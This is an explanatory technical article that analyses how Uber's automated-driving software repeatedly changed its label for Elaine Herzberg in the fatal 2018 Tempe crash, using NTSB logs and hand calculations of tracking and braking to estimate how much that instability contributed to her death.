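# Unstable object classification in fatal automated-driving crashes

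## How an automated car identifies an object and predicts its movement

An automated car's perception system uses camera, lidar and radar data to keep a continuously updated list of the objects around the car. Each entry records an object's position, speed and classification, which may be vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, or a catch-all such as "other" for objects the software cannot identify. The car steers and brakes based on this list. Unstable object classification is a fault in which an entry's classification changes, or the entry disappears and comes back, while the actual person or truck moves normally.

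The best documented death involving unstable classification happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. There is much less evidence of unstable perception in the fatal crashes of Tesla cars into trailers crossing their path, which people often put in the same group.

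To judge whether unstable classification caused these deaths, we need to know what the software does between receiving a sensor signal and sending a brake command. We also need to know this to judge whether the instability had already appeared in minor events, such as small collisions, operator takeovers and false alarms, where someone could have caught it.

### From sensor return to brakes

Engineers usually build driving software as a chain of separate modules. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025), a survey from the Technical University of Munich, lists four: sensing, perception, planning and control. Perception has three steps. Detection finds and labels objects, tracking links sightings of the same object over time, and prediction estimates where each object will go next.

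Uber's Volvo carried eleven cameras, eight radars and one roof-mounted lidar, according to the NTSB. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and this one had a range of over 100 metres. Radar does the same with radio waves, and the car's radars had a range of up to 180 metres. Cameras supply colour and shape. The sensors overlap because each has its own weaknesses, and the software has to combine their data into a single picture of the car's surroundings.

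From each frame of data, the detector produces a set of labeled boxes, one per object. In a typical neural-network detector, the label is the class with the highest score. When two classes score almost alike, as they easily might for a person walking beside a bicycle, a slight change of angle or lighting can change the label. The detector usually passes on only the box and the label. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that this leaves out the surrounding scene, which might have helped a later decision.

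Each box shows where an object is at one instant, so to estimate motion the software has to work out which boxes in successive frames belong to the same object. The common method, tracking-by-detection, keeps a running record, or track, for every object. The track includes the object's motion history, the past positions used to calculate its speed and direction. With each new frame, the tracker first moves every existing track forward to the object's expected position. It then compares the new boxes with those positions, rejects pairings that are implausibly far apart, and picks the best set of matches. A box that matches a track updates it, and a box that matches none starts a new track. If a track has no matching box, the tracker has only the forecast position for that object. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a recent version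 of this method. *CDKF-Track* (2026) describes the main alternative, networks that detect and track in one step, as needing more computation and more training data.

The arithmetic of the update is often some form of Kalman filter, a method for blending a forecast with a measurement. In one dimension, if a track has position x and speed v, the forecast after a time Δt is x + vΔt. When a new measurement z arrives, the filter sets the position to

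(x + vΔt) + K · (z − (x + vΔt))

where K lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the track is uncertain and the sensor is good. The same mismatch also corrects v. The speed in a track therefore carries the effect of every earlier sighting, and software that throws away the track's state throws away its history, whether or not it stored the old positions one by one.

To predict an object's path, an automated car combines the object's tracked position and speed with information about the road. Uber's software also used the object's label. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the Tempe investigation, explains that the software could assign an object a goal, an assumed destination or direction, based on its label and its place on the road. For example, a vehicle in a travel lane would generally get the goal of following that lane. The software then generated possible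 paths from the goal and the object's earlier positions.

The planner compares those paths with the car's own route. The car continues unless one of them crosses its route, in which case the planner decides to slow down, steer around the object or brake hard, and the control module carries out the decision. A planner can also hold back a brake command. Uber's was designed to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because the company was worried about violent manoeuvres in response to hazards that did not exist.

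Each module works from a summary it receives from the previous one. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), this summary often contains only selected facts such as position, velocity, acceleration and distance, and modular designs still lack a demonstrated practical way to stop errors from accumulating from module to module in real time. For example, a planner that receives "stationary, beside the lane" cannot check that description against the lidar data.

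Stratil and colleagues report that companies such as Wayve and NVIDIA have adopted end-to-end systems, which learn to go from raw sensor data to a driving path. They also survey designs that fall between these and systems with separate stages, training detection, tracking and prediction together. Some of these intermediate designs give objects no lasting identity and follow them over time only within the network's internal state. That might make a wrong label less harmful, but without readable tracks, investigators could find it harder to establish what went wrong after a crash.

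### Why speed needs more than one sighting

Based on the NTSB's measurements of the Tempe road, Herzberg was roughly 10 feet from the median curb when the software first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. That position alone is consistent with a person standing still, walking toward the car's lane or walking back to the median.

At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane. The road was 51 feet wide, and taking off two lanes of 13.6 feet and a 4-foot bicycle lane puts the near edge of that lane about 20 feet from the curb. Now there is a speed:

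(20 − 10) / (5.6 − 3.9) = 10 / 1.7 ≈ 5.9 feet per second

which is a brisk walk. Carry it forward for the remaining 3.9 seconds and she arrives at 20 + 5.9 × 3.9, or about 43 feet. The car's lane ran from roughly 33 to 47 feet. The impact supplies a third position: if the car was near the middle of its lane, she was then at about 40 feet, so her pace had hardly changed and the straight-line forecast missed by around 3 feet. These are rounded positions that investigators worked out afterwards. They illustrate the method, and do not establish what Uber's software could have computed that night.

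Resetting an object's history erases its earlier position and keeps only the latest one. The software then treats the object as newly seen, as Uber's did whenever an object's label changed, and cannot calculate its speed until it detects the object again.

Even then, the new speed estimate is unreliable. Suppose each position may be off by 0.3 foot in either direction, so the distance between two positions may be off by 0.6 foot. Over 1.7 seconds, that error changes the computed speed by at most about 0.35 foot per second. But over a tenth of a second, the walker covers only 0.59 foot, so the computed speed could be anywhere from zero to about 12 feet per second. The estimate settles only after several sightings, provided the label doesn't change again first. Meanwhile, a car at 44 mph travels about 65 feet every second.

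Radar is a partial exception because the frequency shift in a single return shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. It shows very little about movement across the beam, which is mostly how a pedestrian moves when crossing a road. In the Tempe log, the first radar detection included a speed estimate. The first lidar detection, 0.4 seconds later, included a note that the software could not determine the object's velocity.

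### Three faults that share a name

People use "classification instability" loosely for label changes, lost tracks and intermittent detection, which look different in a log. In the invented log lines below, each column shows the same person walking at a steady pace.

| Time | Label change | Track lost and re-created | Intermittent detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Track 7, vehicle, 5.9 ft/s | Track 7, pedestrian, 5.9 ft/s | Track 7, pedestrian, 5.9 ft/s, detected |
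| 0.1 s | Track 7, other, 5.9 ft/s (blank after a history reset) | Track 7 ends | Track 7, pedestrian, 5.9 ft/s, forecast only |
| 0.2 s | Track 7, vehicle, 5.9 ft/s (blank after a history reset) | Track 8, pedestrian, speed blank | Track 7, pedestrian, 5.9 ft/s, detected |
| 0.3 s | Track 7, bicycle, 5.9 ft/s (blank after a history reset) | Track 8, pedestrian, 5.2 ft/s | Track 7, pedestrian, 5.9 ft/s, forecast only |

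When an object's label changes, the sensors still detect the object and its measured positions still advance smoothly. How the car brakes depends on what else the designers tied to the label. If the software uses the label to set the object's assumed goal, each change can alter the predicted path, for example from crossing the car's lane to running alongside it. If a change also clears the object's position history, the software loses its estimate of the object's speed too. In software with neither rule, the label could change repeatedly for seconds and barely affect the prediction.

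The tracker can lose an object and start a new track for it even if the label stays correct throughout. The track number shows when this has happened, because track 7, for example, ends and track 8 begins close to where track 7 should have been, with no history. This can happen when a new box is too far from the forecast position for the tracker to match them, or when something hides the object for too long. The planner receives an object without a speed, just as it would after a history reset, so anyone who looks only at the planner's input could mistake this for a labelling problem. A rule that preserves history across label changes would not help, because the error is in the matching.

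A car may detect an object in some frames and miss it in others, or detect it with one sensor but not another. In the method of *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation*, a track with no matching detection keeps its forecast as its new state. This is harmless for a frame or two, but over a longer gap the forecast drifts away from the real object. Gaps can also prevent hard braking more directly, because a designer who fears false alarms may require several detections in a row, or agreement between two sensors, before the car brakes hard. An object that the car detects only in every other frame might never meet that requirement.

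Real logs can be hard to interpret. In Tempe, the radar labeled the object "vehicle" at 5.6 seconds, and the lidar labeled it "other" at 5.2 seconds. The technical report describes the second entry as the lidar's first detection of the object, and the final report adds that the software considered the object new. The second entry could count as a label change, a disagreement between sensors or a new track, and the published table doesn't include the track numbers needed to tell which.

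### Who was supposed to brake

Whether a missing brake command is a system failure depends on what the system was meant to do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, defines the two main categories of system in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). An automated driving system can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only in certain places or conditions. Prototypes count, even with a safety operator on board. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged throughout. Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent, is a separate function that a car in either category may have.

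Automated driving systems have since moved well beyond testing. NHTSA granted its first exemption for commercial robotaxis to Zoox in July 2026, according to the law firm Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

Uber's test car had an automated driving system that did all the driving on a mapped route, except in emergencies, when the one operator on board had to take control to avoid a collision. According to the NTSB, she also had to watch the road and the system, and keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The software did not alert her when it detected an emergency and began its one-second hold on braking. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash,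 so any role the changing labels played has to be argued separately.

In the Tesla crashes, the driver was responsible for watching for trucks the whole time. At Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, a car ran under a semitrailer that was crossing the highway, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes Autopilot, which was on at the time, as a combination of driver assistance systems. When such a system does not brake for a crossing truck, it could mean either that the system lost track of the truck or that its maker never designed it to respond to crossing traffic.

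Crash records vary in how much they show about what the driving system did. NHTSA warns on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that many Level 2 cars have limited means of recording this, and that a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Automated driving systems tend to record far more. Uber's car stored its classifications, predicted paths and planned actions, and the NTSB published a timeline of them down to the last fifth of a second before impact.

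## Reading the log of the Tempe crash

The public evidence on how Uber's software handled Elaine Herzberg is a single table, which the NTSB published in two versions. The first came out on November 5, 2019, in a release of more than 400 pages of documents. Beene and Levin (2019) covered that release for Bloomberg in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*. The second version is in the final report, which the NTSB adopted two weeks later. Each row gives a time relative to impact, the car's speed, the label, the predicted path and a remark on what the system did. The predictions followed rules Uber had written for each label, and they look erratic to a reader who doesn't know those rules.

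### What the software did with a label

Uber's software labeled objects as vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted that a vehicle in a travel lane would follow the lane, and it could predict the same for a bicycle. Herzberg was crossing the northbound lanes from west to east, so that prediction was at a right angle to her actual path.

The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other." The NTSB explains that the direction of an unknown object would also be unknown, so the software treated the object's latest position as fixed and disregarded it unless that position lay directly in the car's path. This rule suits a traffic cone, but it turns a person walking across the road into a series of stationary objects, each a little further across than the last, and the software doesn't treat any of them as an obstacle until one is directly in the car's path.

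The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the nearest crosswalk to Herzberg was 380 feet up the road. But it might still predict from their observed velocity that they would cross midblock, as long as it kept detecting them and labelling them pedestrians. "Pedestrian" was the only label with a documented way for the software to correctly predict the path of someone where she was.

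Any change of label reset the object's history, whatever the old and new labels were. It is unclear whether the software deleted the object's earlier positions or only stopped using them. The NTSB's description of the rule says the software "no longer considered" the history, the remarks in the table call the history "unavailable", and the analysis chapter describes the software as perceiving a new object at each change. The NTSB's web summary adds that the system continued to track the pedestrian until the crash, which is true in the sense that the sensors kept detecting her. Ignoring the old positions and deleting them have the same effect at the moment of a change. The difference would matter to an engineer repairing the software, and it would also matter if the label later switched back, because the software could then have used the old positions again if it had kept them.

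### The last 5.6 seconds

The table below is a shortened version of the NTSB's table. The last column matches each prediction to Uber's rules, based in most rows on the NTSB's remarks.

| Seconds before impact | Label and sensor | Predicted path | Rule behind the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | First sighting; no rule given |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | No goal for "other"; no history |
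| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | History reset |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, beside the car | Label held; vehicles follow their lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times (lidar) | Static at each change, otherwise along the left through lane | History reset at each change; lane goal when the label held |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | History reset |
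| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, beside the car | Label held; bicycles follow their lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's path | No goal for "other"; no history |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's own lane; fully in its path | History reset, but the lane goal applied at once |

Every entry before the 1.5-second row places her outside the car's path. Each label change replaced one harmless forecast with another, because neither a stationary object in the next lane nor a vehicle driving along it would enter the car's path. At the walking pace worked out earlier, about 5.9 feet per second, she would have crossed the line into the car's lane roughly 1.6 seconds before impact. The software first placed her partly in the car's path at 1.5 seconds, which suggests that its estimates of her position were fairly accurate. However, it never forecast that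 she would keep walking.

The label was steady for part of the time, staying at "other" for a full second from 5.2 seconds before impact and at "bicycle" for 1.1 seconds from 2.6 seconds. In the first stretch, the rule for unknown objects made the software treat Herzberg as stationary, and a steadier label would not have changed that. The second stretch is harder to blame on the resets alone, because the software had some motion history again from 2.5 seconds. The NTSB attributes the prediction to that history and the assigned goal, but the software still predicted a bicycle riding up the left lane. Herzberg would have walked about 6 feet sideways during that second, nearly half the width of the lane.

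In the agency's slides, *NTSB Investigations Addressing ADAS Technologies*, Poland (2022) similarly writes that the software relied more on an object's classification than on its previous position to work out its direction of travel. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI-based systems, attributes the failed prediction to the loss of path information at each label change. That fits the rows where the label changed, but it doesn't explain the failure during the second ending 1.5 seconds before impact, when the label stayed the same.

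At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking from the car's left to its right, so this plan would have taken the car through the space she was about to enter. By 1.2 seconds, the manoeuvre was no longer possible and the software registered an emergency. Going by the logged speeds, the car was then a little over 70 feet from her.

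Even the last prediction was wrong about what Herzberg was doing. The software predicted that a bicycle would travel along the car's own lane, and this put her in the car's path only because she had already reached that lane. The label and predicted path did not change again before impact, and a one-second hold on braking took up most of the remaining time.

The rules do not fully explain some rows. At 2.6 seconds and again at 1.2 seconds, the software had just relabelled her a bicycle, she was in a travel lane, and it had no history to use. It predicted a static object at 2.6 seconds but immediately assigned a lane-following goal at 1.2 seconds. In the docket version of the rule, a newly labelled bicycle in a travel lane "is assigned" the goal of moving with traffic, which does not fit the 2.6-second row. The wording in the final report is "could be assigned", which allows both outcomes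 but does not explain why they differed.

After the change to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds before impact, the prediction stayed static for 0.3 seconds, whereas after the change to "bicycle" it became lane-following in only 0.1 seconds. The pedestrian's position may explain the difference, because the NTSB's analysis has her just entering the left through lane at 3.9 seconds, when the lane-following prediction first appears. If so, the software needed a lane to assign her to, as well as more history. The NTSB cautions in a note to the table that path prediction depended on numerous factors beyond those listed.

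The speed column is also easy to misread. The car slowed from 44.8 mph at 3.9 seconds before impact to 43.2 mph at 1.2 seconds because it was approaching a planned right turn at Curry Road, not because it was reacting to Herzberg. The software had generated that plan 3.6 seconds before impact.

### Why she never got the label "pedestrian"

The usual explanation is that Uber had not prepared the car for jaywalkers. Beene and Levin's article opens with it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reproduces a summary in which the car "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker", and Poland's slides mention that the car had no pedestrian classification for someone crossing outside a marked crosswalk.

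The NTSB's final report gives some support for this. A passage below the table attributes the missing label to her crossing away from a crosswalk, in a system whose design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. Yet according to the analysis chapter, the software could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. The rule for predicting the paths of pedestrians away from crosswalks also suggests that the software could label them as pedestrians, since Uber would otherwise have had no use for it.

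The analysis chapter's version is more convincing. The software lacked a goal. This could explain a poor prediction for a person it had correctly labelled a pedestrian, but not why it classified a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle.

The NTSB says little about why the label was missing, beyond remarking that identifying objects is a challenging task for any automated driving system. The bicycle may have given her an outline that was rare in the detector's training data. Darkness may also have contributed, since the forward camera's recording shows her only from about 2 seconds before impact. Both explanations are guesses, because the published evidence does not include the scores the software gave each possible label.

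The distinction matters for assigning responsibility. A reviewer could have found the missing goal by reading Uber's design rules and asking what would happen to a pedestrian in the middle of a block. To discover that the detector failed to recognise a person walking beside a bicycle at night, the reviewer would have needed to test it on such people.

### What the published table leaves out

The NTSB's table lists only changes in label or predicted path, and each value holds until a later row replaces it. The gap between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds therefore means neither changed, not that the sensors lost the pedestrian.

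The row from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds is the exception, because it records an unknown number of changes only as "several times". The spacing of the data points helps to limit that number. The plan to steer around her, made at 1.5 seconds, stayed valid "for next two data points" and had failed by 1.2 seconds, which fits a log with one data point every tenth of a second. At that spacing, the row covers twelve data points. At least one of them must have kept the label of the point before it, since the software sometimes returned to its lane-following prediction, so there were at most eleven changes. "Several" presumably means at least three. The rest of the table dates five more changes individually, or four if the first lidar label is not counted as a change from the radar's. The total could therefore be anywhere from seven to sixteen, or higher if the software updated its labels more often than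 it logged them.

The table also has no column for Herzberg's position or for the software's estimate of her speed. The NTSB does not give the radar's initial speed figure or explain what happened to it once the lidar detected her. Every later label is marked "by lidar", even though the software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras. The software gave some sensors priority over others in tracking an object and favoured recent observations. The table does not show what the radar and cameras were contributing by then. According to the NTSB, the software generated multiple possible paths for each object, but the table gives only one at a time.

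Uber supplied the data, which the final report calls a "comprehensive dataset" and the docket report calls a "data summary of relevant events". At the investigators' request, Uber also provided a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. The investigators built the timeline from the sensor output. The three members of the group responsible for the docket report were an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and an adviser from Volvo.

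Investigators could check the speeds in the table against an independent source, Volvo's own control modules, which had recorded much of the same information about the car's motion. The NTSB found the two sets of data consistent. Volvo's driver-assistance functions were off during automated driving, so the module that would have logged their activity recorded nothing about it. The labels and predicted paths rest on Uber's data alone. This isn't evidence that they are wrong, but an outsider cannot reproduce them from what the NTSB published.

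Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but this doesn't show that perception was working well. Changing an object's label was a normal operation, and Uber had designed the software to drop the object's history afterwards, so neither counted as a fault. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took over and tagged the event on the car's tablet. The label changes produced no similar alert or tag. The rest of Uber's Volvo fleet was running the same system, and a search of its drives for reported faults would have missed this problem too.

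### The preliminary and final accounts

In May 2018, eighteen months before the table appeared, the NTSB outlined some of the details in its much shorter *Preliminary Report*, as Short (2019) noted when the docket came out. That report differs from the final report on several points.

| | Preliminary report, May 2018 | Final report, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact, by radar and lidar | 5.6 seconds, by radar; lidar followed at 5.2 seconds |
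| Car's speed at that point | 43 mph | 44.3 mph |
| Sequence of labels | Unknown object, vehicle, bicycle | Vehicle, other, vehicle, several alternations, bicycle, other, bicycle |
| Emergency detected | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Braking that counted as an emergency | Above 6.5 m/s² | Above 7 m/s², or a rate of change above 5 m/s³ |
| Alert to the operator | None by design | None when the emergency began; a sound 0.2 seconds before impact |
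| History reset | No mention | Part of the explanation |

The most important difference between the preliminary report and the later table is the sequence of labels. The preliminary report lists unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle, which looks like a system slowly approaching the right answer but running out of time. In the later table, the software goes back to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, after more than a second of "bicycle". The preliminary report does mention "varying expectations of future travel path", but a reader in 2018 had no way of knowing that the software also discarded an object's motion history when it changed the label. The report did include a notice that its information might be corrected.

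The two sequences can be reconciled by leaving out the radar's first label. The lidar's labels first appear in the order other, vehicle, bicycle, which matches the preliminary version. In the docket report's text, the system initially classifies Herzberg as an "other" object, but the report's table lists "vehicle" at 5.6 seconds. The text may start from the first lidar detection. In the final report, the text and the table both begin with "vehicle", and that is the version to cite.

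The change from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds is probably minor, since it is only one data point if the log recorded data every tenth of a second. The NTSB gives no reason for this change or for the different braking threshold.

The figures from the preliminary account stayed in use after it was replaced. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on the design of autonomous vehicles, gives 6 seconds, the three-label sequence and 1.3 seconds. Poland's NTSB slides use the same figures on one page and show Herzberg's position at 5.6 and 1.2 seconds on the next.

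Some summaries of the final account introduce new errors. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* says the car misclassified her for 4.1 seconds. That is the time between the first detection and the log entry for 1.5 seconds before impact, but the software never labeled her correctly. At the board meeting in November 2019, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, listed the labels correctly. Fox 10 Phoenix's *NTSB discusses findings on self-driving Uber crash that killed a Tempe woman* quotes him as saying that the system "waffled" between vehicle, bicycle and other. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, gave the list as vehicle, "pedestrian" and other. That error changes the case considerably, because "pedestrian" was the one label that could have led the software to predict a crossing.

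## Working out how much of the Tempe death the instability explains

Uber's software repeatedly changed its label for Elaine Herzberg and then failed to brake for her, but that sequence alone doesn't show that the label changes caused the failure. To test this, we can change one factor, keep everything else about the night the same, and ask whether the car would still have hit her. The NTSB's reports describe no such test of the software running in Tempe, but they give its braking limits and prediction rules, which are enough to estimate the answers by hand. Other factors have been tested in simulations and on tracks, in some cases by companies with a stake in the result.

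### The latest moment to brake

Uber limited the software's braking in two ways. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s², about 0.71 times gravity, and it could not build up faster than 5 m/s³. The brakes therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full strength allowed. At 19.9 m/s (44.5 mph), close to the car's logged speed for most of the approach, the sums are:

Distance while braking builds up: 19.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) / 6 ≈ 25.6 m

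Speed at the end of the build-up: 19.9 − (5 × 1.4²) / 2 = 15.0 m/s

Distance at full allowed braking: 15.0² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.1 m

The car needed about 42 metres (137 feet) to stop. At its travelling speed it covered that distance in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg. This assumes that the brakes respond instantly, and with any delay, braking had to start earlier by the same amount. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which was 0.9 seconds too late.

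Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking beyond either limit, and an obstacle in the lane became one at the same 2.1 seconds. Until then, the software could have stopped for it with ordinary braking and no one-second hold. Once the hold applied, the car was another 20 metres closer by the time it ended. The software then had no permitted way to stop in time unless the obstacle moved or the operator stepped in.

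With an early enough forecast, the car could have stopped, because the software could brake at up to 7 m/s² if this would prevent the collision. The NTSB explained this only after the 2018 account, whose readers could easily conclude that an earlier warning would have made no difference. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of that account, repeats Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control.

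The car also did not have to stop to avoid hitting Herzberg. She was walking, so a slower car would have given her more time to get across. The human-factors analyst Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, cites a police measurement that puts the impact 8.14 feet into a lane about 13.6 feet wide. If she needed another 1.5 seconds to clear the lane with her bicycle, a car that began slowing 4 seconds before the impact could have given her that time by braking at about 2 m/s², less than a third of Uber's limit.

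### Steadier labels and a longer history

The police measurement also gives a better estimate of her walking speed. The car's lane began about 33.4 feet from the median curb, so the impact was about 41.5 feet from it. She was 10 feet from the curb when the radar first detected her, which makes her average speed:

(41.5 − 10) / 5.6 ≈ 5.6 feet per second

Green calculates a walking speed of 6.32 feet per second because he starts the pedestrian about 4 feet nearer the median. At 5.6 feet per second, she reached the edge of the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which agrees with the log. At the 2.1-second deadline for braking, she was still nearly 4 feet outside the lane. To brake in time, the software had to predict that she would keep walking, because software that waited for her to enter the lane would have braked too late however it classified her.

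A consistently wrong label would probably not have produced that forecast. For a full second, starting 5.2 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying the pedestrian as "other" and treated her as stationary.

The steady "bicycle" label between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact is stronger evidence, because the software was building up motion history again. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane as that history grew from about a tenth of a second to a full second.

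Keeping her history through the label changes might therefore have made little difference on its own. The rule for "other" ignored motion anyway, and the software had already predicted a bicycle's path from its lane goal rather than from a second of sideways movement. A longer record could have changed the prediction. By 2.6 seconds before impact, an unbroken lidar history would have covered 2.6 seconds and nearly 15 feet of walking, which is more than the width of a lane and unlike the movement of a bicycle riding along one. But the NTSB does not report how the software weighed an object's history against its goal, so we can't tell whether the longer record would have changed the prediction.

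The correct label looks much more likely to have saved her, because the software could predict a midblock crossing for someone it kept labelling a pedestrian. The lidar first detected her 3.1 seconds before the braking deadline. If it had labelled her a pedestrian from then on, the software would have had time to measure her speed and brake. This is not certain, because the NTSB says only that the software "might" have predicted a crossing.

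Instability could have been decisive if the detector had gotten the label right half the time, switching between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". Each switch would have reset the victim's tracking history, which the software needed to predict that she would cross. In Tempe, the software never reached the correct label, so the resets had no good prediction to interrupt.

These factors also need testing in pairs, because one fault can mask the effect of another. Suppose the software had ignored goals and predicted every object's path from its motion, but had still reset the history at each label change. The label changed to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact, so by the 2.1-second deadline the software would have had half a second of new history. If each position could be off by 0.3 foot in either direction, the error assumed earlier for illustration, the software's estimate of her speed would have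 been within 1.2 feet per second of the true value. At speeds in that range, her predicted position at impact would have been 39 to 44 feet from the curb, inside the car's lane. The software could have forecast the conflict at the deadline, but with no time left for processing or brake delay.

The software could also have made the forecast earlier, during the steady "other" period. About 4.7 seconds before impact, after half a second of lidar data, the same calculation puts the pedestrian 36 to 47 feet from the curb, again in the car's lane. The reset at 4.2 seconds would then have erased the speed estimate. If the software had kept the history, it could have held that forecast from 4.7 seconds onward and refined it.

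By this estimate, the resets could have removed more than two seconds of usable warning from software that gave enough weight to motion. Uber's software gave motion too little weight to benefit from the warning. The estimate assumes clean position data every tenth of a second, which the real lidar may not have supplied, but it suggests that linking direction to the label did more harm than changing the label.

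### Uber's simulation with newer software

After the crash, the NTSB asked Uber what its later software changes would have done in Tempe. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018 and reported that it correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. The simulated car began "controlled braking" more than 4 seconds before impact. According to the final report, this prevented the crash.

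The result is plausible because the car was about 80 metres away 4 seconds before impact and could have stopped in that distance with an average deceleration of about 2.5 m/s².

But the simulation can't show how much the reset rule mattered, because Uber had changed many things at once. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross between crosswalks. Uber had also removed the one-second hold, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up, from 5 m/s³ to 20 m/s³. The NTSB says the version included "other changes" but doesn't list them.

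The reported result suggests that recognition improved a great deal. If the new software identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and kept that label, a new rule for preserving an object's history through label changes would not have applied after that point. With that label, even the old rules might have predicted that she would cross. Better recognition alone could have produced the result, as could some combination of the other changes.

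Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had been studying for months. Passing it shows that the new software could handle that recording, but not how it would handle a different person with a different bicycle, or whether its labels would be steadier on another road.

A more useful test would have run the sensor data from the crash through the software used that night, changing only the reset rule. A second run could have kept the resets and removed the lane goals, and a third could have changed both. Comparing when the software first predicted a conflict in each run would have answered most of the question. Uber had the recording and both versions of the software, but the NTSB's reports give only the result with all the changes together.

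### The one-second hold on braking

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Uber's action suppression rule, meant to guard against false alarms, then delayed braking by a second.

Removing only that rule would have made very little difference. Because the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. Without the rule, it would have started doing both one second earlier. The operator took about a second to turn the wheel after looking up. If she had reacted as quickly to the earlier sound, she would have turned it about 0.2 seconds before impact.

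For the car to brake hard, Uber would also have had to drop its rule against braking hard when this could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it. The result then depends on how quickly the braking could build up. For each case, the table gives the speed at which the car would have reached the actual point of impact, starting at 43.2 mph from 73 feet away.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
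|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³, Uber's limits at the time | 31 to 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³, the later limit | 22 to 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | About 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately, about the average police found possible for this car and road | Stops about 5 feet short |

The ranges allow for the car already slowing gently before the right turn. The last two rows assume instant full braking, which no real car achieves.

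In the 18 mph case, the collision would have had about a fifth of the energy of the real one. The car would also have arrived 0.4 seconds later, when Herzberg would have been 2.5 feet farther across the road. The damage to the real car was slightly toward its right side, so she might have been near the edge of its front by then. This case requires Uber to have removed the one-second hold, the rule against braking to soften a crash, and the limit on braking build-up, though people who blame the hold alone for the death often picture something like it. With the build-up limit still in place, the car would have hit her at over 30 mph.

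The hold could have contributed to the severity of the crash without explaining why the software recognised her so late. The NTSB considered a brief hold technically defensible in a prototype, because such software makes mistakes. It objected to combining the hold with a design that did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable.

### Volvo's emergency braking

Volvo's emergency braking system, City Safety, could also have braked for Herzberg if Uber had left it on. It used its own radar and camera, so unstable labels in Uber's software would not have affected whether it recognised her.

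Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The model detected her as a collision risk at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began automatic braking at 1.4 seconds. Without any action by the driver, the car slowed enough for her to get past in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

That result is encouraging, but Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Its system was also near its stated limits. The NTSB says City Safety could avoid or mitigate pedestrian collisions at up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at 43.8 mph 1.5 seconds before impact, just before the simulated braking began. The NTSB also says the system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian. A car braking from 43 mph would still be travelling at 15 mph or more, so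 it is unclear why every remaining impact in the simulation was below 10 mph.

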